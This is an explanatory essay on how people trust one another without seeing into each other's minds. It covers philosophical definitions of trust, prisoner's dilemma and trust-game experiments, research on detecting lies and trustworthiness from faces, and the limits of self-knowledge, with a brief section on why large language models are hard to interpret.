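# Human trust without full transparency: what cooperation among people teaches about trusting opaque agents

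## What is trust, and what stays hidden when we trust someone?

Trust is a way of depending on other people without seeing into their minds. Buying food, taking a taxi, lending money and seeing a doctor all involve it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have competing theories of trust, but most start from the same situation: someone puts something they care about where another person could harm it.

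Leaving a child with a new babysitter is an everyday example of trust. The parents have talked to him for twenty minutes, and a neighbour has recommended him. They cannot see how competent he is, including whether he would know what to do if the child choked on a grape. They cannot see his motives either. He may be fond of children, need the money, or hope for more work from the family, and these motives look about the same to the parents before they leave. They also cannot see the reasoning that leads him from what he knows and wants to a decision, or how he will behave when nobody is watching.

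People easily overlook a trusted person's reasoning because they tend to assume that someone capable and well-meaning will do the right thing. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He is as good at minding children as other sitters, and he means well. Baier counts him as untrustworthy in his role because he has misjudged what the parents left to his discretion.

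You can learn about one of these things without learning about the others. A first-aid certificate is evidence of competence but hardly of motive. A camera in the living room records conduct, but if the sitter knows about it, it records only how he behaves when he thinks someone may be looking. The economist Partha Dasgupta (2002), in *Social Capital and Economic Performance*, made a related distinction between hidden information, which the other person has and you lack, and actions you cannot observe. The sitter's skill and motives are hidden information, which the parents can try to uncover before they hire him. What he does at nine o'clock is an unobserved action, which no interview can reveal in advance.

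### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to plan on it behaving a certain way, whatever makes it do so. On the philosopher Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adopts, a person who relies on an event doesn't have to be certain it will happen and only has to plan as if it will. People rely on chairs and the weather, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes, and they also rely on one another. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

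To trust someone is to rely on them and accept being vulnerable to their choices. This is close to the standard definition in psychology, "the willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", which comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman and is quoted in *Normal acts of irrational trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005). Most philosophers think trust also involves something more, such as counting on the other person's good will or on a commitment they have made, but they disagree about what. They broadly agree that someone whose trust fails can feel betrayed, and not just annoyed as they would be by a broken alarm clock.

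People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier describes shoppers who learn that somebody has deliberately poisoned food in their local shop. They may have to keep buying there, and they may now count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They rely on other people's fear where they used to take good will for granted. People can also rely on someone and trust him at once. A customer can rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep the food safe, and also trust him not to want his customers harmed.

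Trust is an attitude of the person taking the risk (the trustor), while trustworthiness is a property of the person who can honour or betray that trust (the trustee). Either can exist without the other. Trust is well placed when the trustee is trustworthy, meaning both able and willing to do what the trustor trusts them to do. A trustee can have one of these qualities without the other. Dasgupta illustrates this with a local police force, building on a distinction by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. If the force has too few officers to make the rounds, residents lack confidence in its ability to prevent burglaries. If its officers are corrupt, residents do not trust it, however many officers it has.

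Trust is well-founded when it matches the evidence about how the trustee will behave, even if the outcome is bad. Parents who hire a sitter after three previous families praised him have well-founded trust, even if he falls asleep on the sofa that evening. Parents who hire the first stranger to answer an advertisement and come home to a happy child were lucky. More trust is therefore not always an improvement. Suspicion can also fail to match the evidence, as when a couple refuse to leave the house although everything they know about the sitter is favorable.

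In most cases trust has three parts, as in "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who trusts a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a daughter. Baier says instead that A trusts B with some valued thing C, which emphasizes the discretion B gains over how to look after it. Some philosophers doubt that the three-part form is the basic one, since an infant seems to trust its mother with no particular task in mind. But for adults deciding whom to depend on, the third part matters a great deal, because evidence for trust has to bear on the task. Ten summers of healthy houseplants are weak evidence of how the neighbour would handle a feverish child.

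### Why trust starts where checking stops

Parents who could watch a babysitter all evening, and step in at once, would have little need for trust. Dasgupta builds this into his definition, in which trust concerns expectations about other people's actions when those actions affect what we should do and we have to choose before we can observe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his earlier wording, that trust is relevant "before one can monitor the actions of … others", and adds the case of people who could monitor others but choose not to, out of respect.

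The word "before" is slightly misleading, as Dasgupta notes, because the other person may already have acted. The difficulty may be that nobody can verify what they did, now or later. Goeschl and Jarke give health care and car repair as examples. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still does not know whether the old part needed replacing, and may not find out even after ten years with the same mechanic.

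Too much checking also undermines trust. Suppose A trusts B to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows B the whole way. Most people would say that A has stopped trusting B, or never did. Philosophers have not settled how much monitoring is too much, but glancing at the clock when B gets home does no damage. Taking precautions is also compatible with trust. A parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car is preparing for a bad outcome, but can still trust the teenager.

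Checking often moves the need for trust somewhere else. Parents who hire through an agency that vets its sitters have less to find out about the sitter, but they depend on the agency's honesty and care. Dasgupta makes the same point about contracts and courts. If people lose faith in whoever enforces agreements, they stop trusting one another to keep them. He calls trust fragile because damage to it in one place can destroy much of it elsewhere.

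A promise alone is not enough reason to trust someone. On Dasgupta's account, you trust someone to do a thing because you expect him to choose to do it, given what you know of his disposition, his options and their consequences, his knowledge and his ability. Dasgupta therefore advises people, before they enter an agreement, to consider how the world will look to the other person when the time comes to deliver, and to reason backward from there to their own decision.

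### Two games

Game theorists have reduced this kind of situation to a few simple games. The most famous is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The usual story has two prisoners deciding whether to confess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a friendlier one about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to give away the cap they have. Say that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

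| | Rose gives her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives his cap** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps his cap** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Giving counts as cooperating, and keeping counts as defecting. If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. So if Bill cares only about his own payoff, he keeps his cap whatever Rose does, and by the same reasoning Rose keeps hers. They end with 1 each, when an exchange would have given them 2 each. Any game has this structure if T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 3), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0).

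Bill can decide without knowing anything about Rose. Even if he could read her mind and saw that she was about to hand over her cap, a selfish Bill would keep his own. Reading the other player's mind does not by itself produce cooperation in this game. For that, something has to change what the players want or what will happen to them afterwards.

In the trust game, what the first player should do depends on what the second player will do. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the version that most experimenters now use. In the common set-up, described in EconPort's *Investment Game*, two strangers start with $10 each. The first player, the trustor, may send any part of the $10 to the second, the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much to send back, which ends the game. If the trustor sends *s*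 and the trustee returns *r*, the trustor ends with 10 − *s* + *r* dollars and the trustee with 10 + 3*s* − *r*.

| Trustor sends | Trustee returns | Trustor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $30 |
| $10 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Dasgupta advises solving the game by starting from the end. Every dollar the trustee returns costs the trustee a dollar and brings no later benefit, so a purely self-interested trustee returns nothing. A trustor who foresees this expects to end with 10 − *s* dollars, and so does best by sending nothing. Both then leave with $10, although they could each have left with $20. Real players mostly depart from this prediction, but experimenters use it as the baseline for measuring their behavior.

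An older, simpler version of the trust game, by the economist David Kreps, shows how much confidence a trustor needs. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) gives the payoffs. Without trust, both players get $0. If the trustor trusts and the trustee honours it, both get $10. If the trustee abuses it, the trustee gets $15 and the trustor loses $5. Let *p* be the trustor's estimate of the probability that the trustee will honour trust. For a trustor who cares only about the average payoff, trusting is worthwhile when 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) is greater than zero, that is, when *p* is above one third. The trustor can therefore have good reason to trust while still quite unsure about the trustee, but needs some basis for judging whether *p* is above one third.

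The babysitter's evening has the same form. The parents choose freely whether to go out, the sitter acts later, he can abuse their trust only if they extend it, and if he does, they are worse off than if they had stayed at home. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi take these four features of a trust situation from the sociologist James Coleman. Berg and colleagues deliberately left nearly everything that would reassure real parents out of the laboratory version. Their players had no reputation to protect through repeated play, no contract and no threat of punishment. Experimenters can add these protections back one at a time to measure the effect of each.

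### How an AI model is opaque

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots and software agents, is hard to read for a different reason than a babysitter is: its developers can see its inner workings but mostly cannot interpret them. Nobody writes its behaviour down as rules. Its developers set up a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure gradually changes these until the network's outputs score well on the training tasks. The developers can then inspect every parameter, copy the whole model and run it repeatedly on the same input, none of which anyone can do with a person. But they mostly cannot say what the parameters mean, or trace why a given input led to a given output. In late 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company publishes its research on this problem, still carried the statement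 that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), a group drawn from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, titled their survey of the field *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers have made progress. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe the sparse autoencoder, a technique for picking out patterns in a model's internal activity, as a valuable tool. But even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models come to behave in certain ways, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage reproduced in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

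### What people use instead

People had to cooperate without seeing into one another's minds long before anyone built an opaque artificial agent. In *A Matter of Trust*, Dasgupta (2011) describes four settings in which a promise can be credible, each with its own requirements. Mutual affection makes promises credible within a household, where people know one another well, but a household is too small for most of what people want to do together. A general disposition to keep one's word would make promises credible among strangers if they could tell who has it and how strongly. Courts and police can punish a broken agreement, provided someone can verify the breach and the enforcers are honest. People can also enforce agreements among themselves, for instance by refusing to deal again with anyone who cheats, but this deters only those who stand to lose from it.

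The parents may be relying on several of these at once. A grandmother would come out of love. The new sitter may be conscientious, he knows that the law protects the child, and he would like the family to call him again. Each of these gives the parents some reason to expect a good evening without knowing what he is thinking, but each depends on a fact about him or his circumstances that could be different. A sitter who is leaving town tomorrow, for example, does not need another booking. What do people rely on when they can't see what someone is thinking, and what does each of these substitutes require to work? How far any of them can extend to an AI system depends on those requirements, since the system may have no future bookings to lose.

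## How well can people read one another's intentions?

On average, people read one another's intentions only slightly better than they would by guessing. Psychologists have found this by checking people's impressions of someone against the truth, or against what the person went on to do. The parents talked to the babysitter for twenty minutes, and most parents would come away from such a talk with an impression that he was honest or that something about him was wrong. If impressions like these were reliable, people could do without most of the other supports for trust.

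### Telling lies from truths

Most of the evidence is about detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges had never met the speakers, saw or heard them only briefly, and had no lie detector or special training. Usually half of the statements were lies, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 54%, correctly classifying 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

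Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies. Relative to the variation among judges, the average advantage over chance is about as large as a typical effect in social psychology. Judges did better when they could hear a lie than when they could only watch it. But speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive, which Bond and DePaulo connect to a stereotype of liars as anxious and guilt-ridden. Honest people can also fit this stereotype when a lot depends on being believed. An honest but nervous sitter who badly needs the job may look more deceptive than a relaxed one who is lying about his experience.

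Judges correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies because they tended to believe what they heard, calling about 57% of all statements true. According to truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, this habit is sensible because most of what people tell each other is honest. The habit also makes accuracy depend on how many of the statements are lies. If a fraction *t* of statements is true, Bond and DePaulo's rates give an overall accuracy of 0.61*t* + 0.47(1 − *t*), which is 54% when half the statements are true and about 60% when nine in ten are. In the second case, a listener who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective, including the effects of using equal numbers of truths and lies, as nearly all the experiments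 do.

When few statements are lies, most accusations of lying can be wrong. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, judges with Bond and DePaulo's rates would catch 47 of the lies but also call 351 of the 900 truths lies, so only about 12% of their accusations would be correct. People outside the laboratory probably suspect lies less often than participants told to look for them, but they would then also miss more lies.

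Speakers overestimate how much they reveal. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded one true and one false account of a news event, and earned more if viewers believed them. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51%. Viewers did little better than chance at telling true from false. If people overestimate how often their lies will be caught, they may avoid telling some that listeners would have missed.

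These findings concern judgements of strangers based only on their manner and words. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. Markowitz and Levine (2026) note in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* that, according to Levine's theory, the best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions. The usual laboratory task rules out both. Parents who phone the sitter's previous family are gathering evidence, so the 54% figure does not apply to what they are doing.

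### Are the judges bad, or the clues?

People might be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to see. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tried to separate these explanations with the lens model, a standard way of analysing judgement. In this model, a judge must infer lying from cues, such as hesitation or a confused story. Accuracy depends on how closely the cues correlate with lying and on how well the judge weighs them.

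Hartwig and Bond examined 66 behaviours in 153 samples to find which cues judges use to decide whether someone is lying. People say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact had only a weak correlation with their judgements (−.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Speakers looked deceptive mainly when they seemed incompetent (.59) or ambivalent (.49). The cues that made people look deceptive overlapped substantially with those that accompanied actual lying, with correlations of .59 and .72 in two analyses. So people's intuitions were better than their stated theories, and they already used the available cues roughly as they should, but those cues were only weak signs of lying.

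Teaching people better cues should therefore achieve little. *I Told You So!* (2026) is consistent with this: people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognizing true statements but no better at identifying lies. Hartwig and Bond instead recommend making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently. Interviewers can do this by making lying more mentally demanding. According to figures collected by Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, this raises accuracy to about 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

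Software can detect some signs of lying in people's words that listeners miss. Loconte and colleagues found an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 computer models that classify written or transcribed statements, where half the statements were lies. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, human judges got 46% right and a purpose-built algorithm got 67%. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* points to one reason people miss these signs. Its participants played a game in which they could also lie, and they caught only 36% of the lies they met. They paid too little attention to how surprising an event was, and too much to whether they had just been lying themselves.

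Hartwig and Bond's conclusion therefore seems safer for behaviour than for the statistical patterns in what people say. But the 74.4% figure is probably too high. Researchers could fully verify the truth of the statements in only about one in eight of the research reports, and models were less accurate on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Very different methods also seem to level off at 70–75%. General-purpose language models do no better than people. In Markowitz and Levine's test, four of these models averaged about 54.5% accuracy on 700 statements, with or without access to the leading theories of deception. If only a tenth of statements were lies, even a detector that was right about 75% of truths and 75% of lies would make three false accusations for every correct one.

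### Faces

People also form impressions without having a conversation, for example from a photograph on an agency's website. Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2017), in *Can we detect cooperators by looking at their face?*, reviewed experiments that compare such impressions with behaviour in economic games. They concluded that people can detect cooperativeness with small but real accuracy after meeting someone or watching a video, and have more trouble with still pictures. In their earlier photograph experiments, players in a trust game were slightly more likely to send money to trustees who had honoured trust. Accuracy in studies of this kind is about 55%.

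Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, doubted these results. Several of the studies that found accuracy had reused the same photographs, and some had deliberately picked photographs that earlier judges got right. Their findings also conflicted. One team found accuracy only for men's faces, and only when hair and other features were visible. Another found it only when the photographs were cropped to show just the face, and it was higher for women's faces.

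Jaeger and colleagues ran two studies in Zurich with real money at stake in every decision. They photographed 31 trustees, who had stated how much of a transferred 30 francs they would give back. In the first study, 131 players saw the trustees' faces one at a time and decided whether to send each of them 10 francs. Some players saw photographs altered to make the trustees look more or less trustworthy. Players relied heavily on looks, and a more trustworthy-looking version of the same face multiplied the odds of trust by 2.7. But among players who saw the real photographs, trust had no detectable relation to how much a trustee returned. These players earned 257 francs on average, while someone choosing at random would have earned 260. Because the trustees returned so little, someone who never trusted would have earned 310. In the second study, 266 people guessed how much each trustee returned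 and were paid for accuracy. They also failed to predict the amounts, whether the pictures were cropped or not.

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) pooled the wider literature and found some accuracy in judgments of trustworthiness from faces. Across faces, the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy was .14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. A second analysis measured how accurate individual perceivers were and found a correlation of .27. In that analysis, perceivers judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness more accurately than honesty or whether someone would return money.

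The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Zurich studies used only thirty-one faces, too few to reliably detect a correlation as weak as .14. Foo and colleagues call the accuracy they found "unlikely to be of practical utility". The Zurich players also got no practical benefit from judging faces, but they kept acting on those judgments.

### Talking first

The parents have more to go on than a photograph, and the sitter knows what the conversation is for. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested a similar situation in a 1993 experiment. Students who did not know one another talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. The payoffs were the same as in the cap exchange, but in dollars. The students could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced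 the promise, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to appear cooperative. They still predicted one another's choices better than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, in *We can see inside*, pooled this experiment with two replications by other researchers and three studies of their own. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that he predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions carry no information. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a margin of error from 1.34 to 3.57. At that ratio, if players expected 60% of defectors to cooperate, they would expect about 77% of cooperators to do so.

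The individual results varied a lot, and the first study by Sparks and colleagues found nothing:

| Study | Talk before the game | Players expected a game? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | Yes | Above chance |
| Brosig | 10 minutes, pairs | Yes | Odds ratio 2.58 |
| Reed and colleagues | 10 minutes, pairs | Yes | Above chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | Yes | Odds ratio 0.90 (no better than chance) |
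| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | Yes | Odds ratio 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 10–20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | Yes | Odds ratio 4.00 |
| Manson and colleagues | 10 minutes, groups of 3 | No | 109 of 206 correct; chance would give 108 |

The last row reports a different kind of experiment, from *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013). The researchers told 105 students only that they would be making conversation. After ten minutes, they had the students play an unannounced one-shot prisoner's dilemma and asked each player to guess what the others had done. The guesses were no better than chance. The researchers also couldn't find the signs that players should have looked for. An earlier team had reported that people who crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their face and hands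 were about to act selfishly, but those gestures did not predict selfish choices in this experiment.

The surprise is probably part of the explanation. Players who expect a game can question each other about it and make promises, so they can judge a specific promise rather than only a stranger's general character. A promise can also make the speaker more likely to cooperate, which may account for some of the players' apparent skill at reading intentions. But the experiments differ in other ways. Manson's players talked for less time than Frank's. They also guessed after making their own choices, whereas Reed's players guessed first. In Manson's experiment, 87% of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice. The team that studied the four gestures had also used a surprise game, and found that strangers who talked face to face predicted each other better than strangers who chatted online.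 No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

Players in the small-talk experiment would have done better to ignore their impressions and guess "cooperate" every time, which would have been right in 136 of 206 cases, or about two thirds. The Zurich players who never trusted would also have beaten those who studied the faces. In both cases, knowing roughly how people generally behave in that situation was more useful than trying to read the individual.

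### Why a mark of honesty invites imitation

Even if these experiments missed some better sign of honesty, there is reason to doubt that it would stay reliable for long. Suppose that in Kreps's version of the trust game honest people have a distinctive smile, and trustors trust only people who smile that way. A dishonest person without the smile earns nothing, but one who copies it earns $15, while an honest person earns $10. Copying therefore spreads, whether people learn it by practice or natural selection favours those who do it well.

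As more people imitate the smile, it becomes weaker evidence of honesty. Trusting is worthwhile in this game as long as more than a third of the people with the smile are honest. If 20 people in 100 are honest, the smile is worth acting on until 40 others have copied it. After that, trustors should ignore it, and it no longer benefits anyone, including the honest. Biologists call such a mark a greenbeard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one.

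Frank replies with a theory, also associated with the economist Jack Hirshleifer, that emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous even when it is against their own interest, and that these emotions show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. Manson and colleagues object that being hard to fake is not enough. If a defector appeared who could show these signs as easily as a cooperator, he would do very well, and others like him would spread.

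The argument limits how informative a visible sign can remain, but the sign can still convey some information. Imitators do best while they are rare, and observers have more reason to be wary as imitators become common. Manson and colleagues accept that such an arms race could settle into frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. The pooled conversation experiments found modest accuracy, which is about what one would expect in that case, though other explanations also fit. The argument would not apply to a sign if showing it harmed a dishonest person more than being trusted helped him, but showing a friendly face does not usually do that much harm.

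### People are partly opaque to themselves

If the parents ask the sitter why he wants the job, even an honest answer is only as accurate as his knowledge of his own motives. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson questioned such self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their judgements, and offer a plausible cause instead.

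Critics have attacked the use of such results to draw conclusions about individual minds, because the position effect shows up only in the group as a whole. Some people who chose the right-hand pair might have chosen it anyway, so the experiment cannot show which of them gave a false reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report their thoughts while working through a task, but that asking them afterwards for causes encourages guesswork. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but said that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

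The same group had devised a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be right. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the count included swaps they later claimed to have noticed. They noticed no more of the swaps when the two women looked very different.

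After researchers swapped the photographs, most participants explained the choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. But a few participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so people sometimes still gave their true reason.

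Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap and were too polite to mention it. A fair objection is that choosing between two strangers' faces hardly matters to anyone. The middling ratings for emotion and detail suggest that participants were not completely indifferent, and similar swaps of tastes and smells often go unnoticed too, but none of these choices resembles deciding whether to keep a promise. Failing to notice a swap is also partly a failure of memory or attention. The experiment shows that people can invent a reason without realising it, but not that they usually do. Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people normally invent their reasons, but they draw no conclusion about the mechanism.

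Parents who ask a babysitter about his motives learn what he believes about himself, if he answers sincerely. They can better predict how he will behave at their house by finding out whether he stayed awake at the last three houses where he worked, which they can do even if he doesn't understand his own motives.

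## Why do strangers trust each other when nothing enforces honesty?

Most people will risk some money on a stranger who could keep all of it without consequences. Parents hiring a babysitter can phone the sitter's previous families, but Berg and colleagues removed every reassurance of that kind from their 1995 trust game to see whether anyone would still send money.

The players were undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, each with $10. The procedure was double-blind, meaning that neither the other players nor the experimenters could trace a decision to the person who made it. Otherwise, a student might have been generous to impress a professor. Of the 32 trustors, 30 sent something, including five who sent the full $10, and the average was $5.16. Selfish players who expected one another to be selfish would have sent nothing.

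On average, trustors ended up about 50 cents worse off than if they had kept everything, because trustees returned only about $4.66 after the experimenters tripled the money. Individual results varied widely. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. The six trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and the five who sent $10 got back $10.20. The other 19 got back about 65 cents for each dollar they sent. These groups are small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

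Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. This "social history" could have encouraged or discouraged cooperation, because it showed both that many trustees had kept the money and that sending $5 or $10 had paid off. Trustors sent an average of $5.36, about as much as before, and trustees returned an average of $6.46, so trustors now made an average profit of $1.10. The rise in returns was statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence that the history caused it.

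Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) tested whether trustors sent money because they had failed to think the game through. They presented the information differently and used a questionnaire to prompt players to reason strategically. To their surprise, none of these changes reduced the amount trustors sent.

Later experiments have mostly repeated the pattern. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Trustors sent half of their money on average, and trustees returned 37% of what they had available, as summarized by Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) in *The determinants of trust*. When the experimenter triples the money, a trustor needs a third of it back to break even, so a return of 37% gives him $1.11 for each dollar sent, slightly more than breaking even. Trustors have done worse in some experiments. Trustees in the first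 Berg experiment returned 30%. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, where trustees started with no money of their own, trustors recovered only 60% of what they sent in one experiment and 47% in another.

How much people send and return depends a good deal on how the experiment is run and who takes part. Trustors send less when the experimenter pays only a random selection of players, and less in Africa than in North America. Trustees return less if they are students, if they play both roles, or if the experimenter multiplies the money by a smaller number. The double-blind procedure makes no significant difference, according to the highlights of *Trust games*, so a wish to look good to the experimenter probably explains little of the trust.

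Johnson and Mislin also found that people send less to a simulated counterpart. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis with 84 games, explains that in the games classed this way, the experimenters told players that the partner was a real person. Many of the experimenters did not report checking whether players believed this, so players may have sent less because they suspected a trick. The effect was also not statistically significant in the earlier version. Different experiments are needed to learn how people treat a partner they know is artificial.

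### What does sending money measure?

A trustor who sends $5 may expect to get it back, or he may be generous. The trust game alone cannot separate these motives, because both lead to the same choice. Economists measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money with another who has no decision to make. Since the recipient can't return anything, the first player can't be giving in the hope of repayment.

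Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, used this idea to take the trust game apart. He compared it with two other games:

- In the control for trustors, the experimenter still tripled the money, but the trustee could not send any back. If trustors send more in the ordinary game than here, the difference reflects an expectation of return.
- In the control for trustees, the money arrived automatically, without anyone having chosen to send it. If trustees return more in the ordinary game than here, the difference reflects reciprocity, the wish to repay someone for trusting them.

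Cox found both differences, but players in the first control still gave away 36% of their money on average. Trustors in ordinary trust games send about half, so much of what looks like trust may be generosity.

Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the three games online with participants in the United States. Trustors again sent less money when the trustee could not return any. But trustees who received the money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partner had chosen to send it. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, found the same pattern among people recruited from an online job market. So there is fairly solid evidence that trustors expect something back, but weaker evidence that trustees return money to repay trust, since they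 might have shared it anyway.

Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, reached a similar view of trustees by having the same people play all the games. Their 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States sent 45% of their money in the trust game and 24% in the version where the recipient could not return any. How much trustees returned depended mainly on how generous they were in the dictator game, and much less on how much they had received. How much trustors sent depended mostly on the return they expected, but also on their generosity. Of those who sent money, 38% expected to get back less than they sent.

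In the largest of these studies, generosity was the strongest predictor for trustors as well. Kovacs and colleagues had 7,236 people play, in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States. Giving in a dictator game accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much people sent, expected returns for less than 5%, and willingness to take risks for about 1%. Part of the disagreement with Ashraf and colleagues may come from how the two studies measured expected returns. Kovacs and colleagues asked everyone what they would expect back from sending 5 units out of 10, regardless of what they had sent, while the students in the Ashraf study reported what they expected from their own transfers. Neither study comes close to fully explaining trust, and 82% of the variation in the larger one remained unexplained.

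### Betrayal and bad luck

Money lost to a dishonest partner may also hurt more than the same money lost by chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, devised a way to measure the difference. The trustor could take a sure $10, which also gave the trustee $10, or let the trustee decide the outcome. The trustee could then honour that trust, which gave each of them $15, or betray it, which gave the trustee $22 and the trustor $8. If *p* is the probability that the trustor gets $15, he does better on average by trusting when 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is greater than 10, which is when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

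Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trustors for the lowest probability of getting a trustworthy trustee at which they would take the risk. They compared each answer with the true proportion of trustworthy trustees. If the proportion was at least as high as the answer, the trustor's payoff depended on what his trustee did. Otherwise, he received a sure $10. Trustors had no reason to misstate their threshold, because doing so could only make them miss a gamble they wanted or commit them to one they didn't want.

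Other participants answered the same question about gambles settled by a random draw. In one version the draw decided both players' payoffs, and in the other there was no second player.

| Who or what decides the outcome | Trustors or gamblers | Average lowest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, one player | 25 | 37% |
| Random draw, two players | 29 | 32% |
| The trustee | 31 | 54% |

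The last two situations have identical payoffs, so the gap between 32% and 54% should come from having a person make the choice. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion, the extra displeasure people feel when someone abuses their trust. If the bad outcome is worth *u* dollars to the trustor, his threshold is (10 − *u*)/(15 − *u*). A threshold of 54% makes *u* about 4, so being betrayed and left with $8 would feel like being left with about $4. This assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount and get no extra pleasure when a partner honours their trust.

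Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal aversion*, extended the experiment to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Across all six countries, people demanded better odds from a person than from chance. The difference was statistically significant in four of the countries individually and was largest in Oman.

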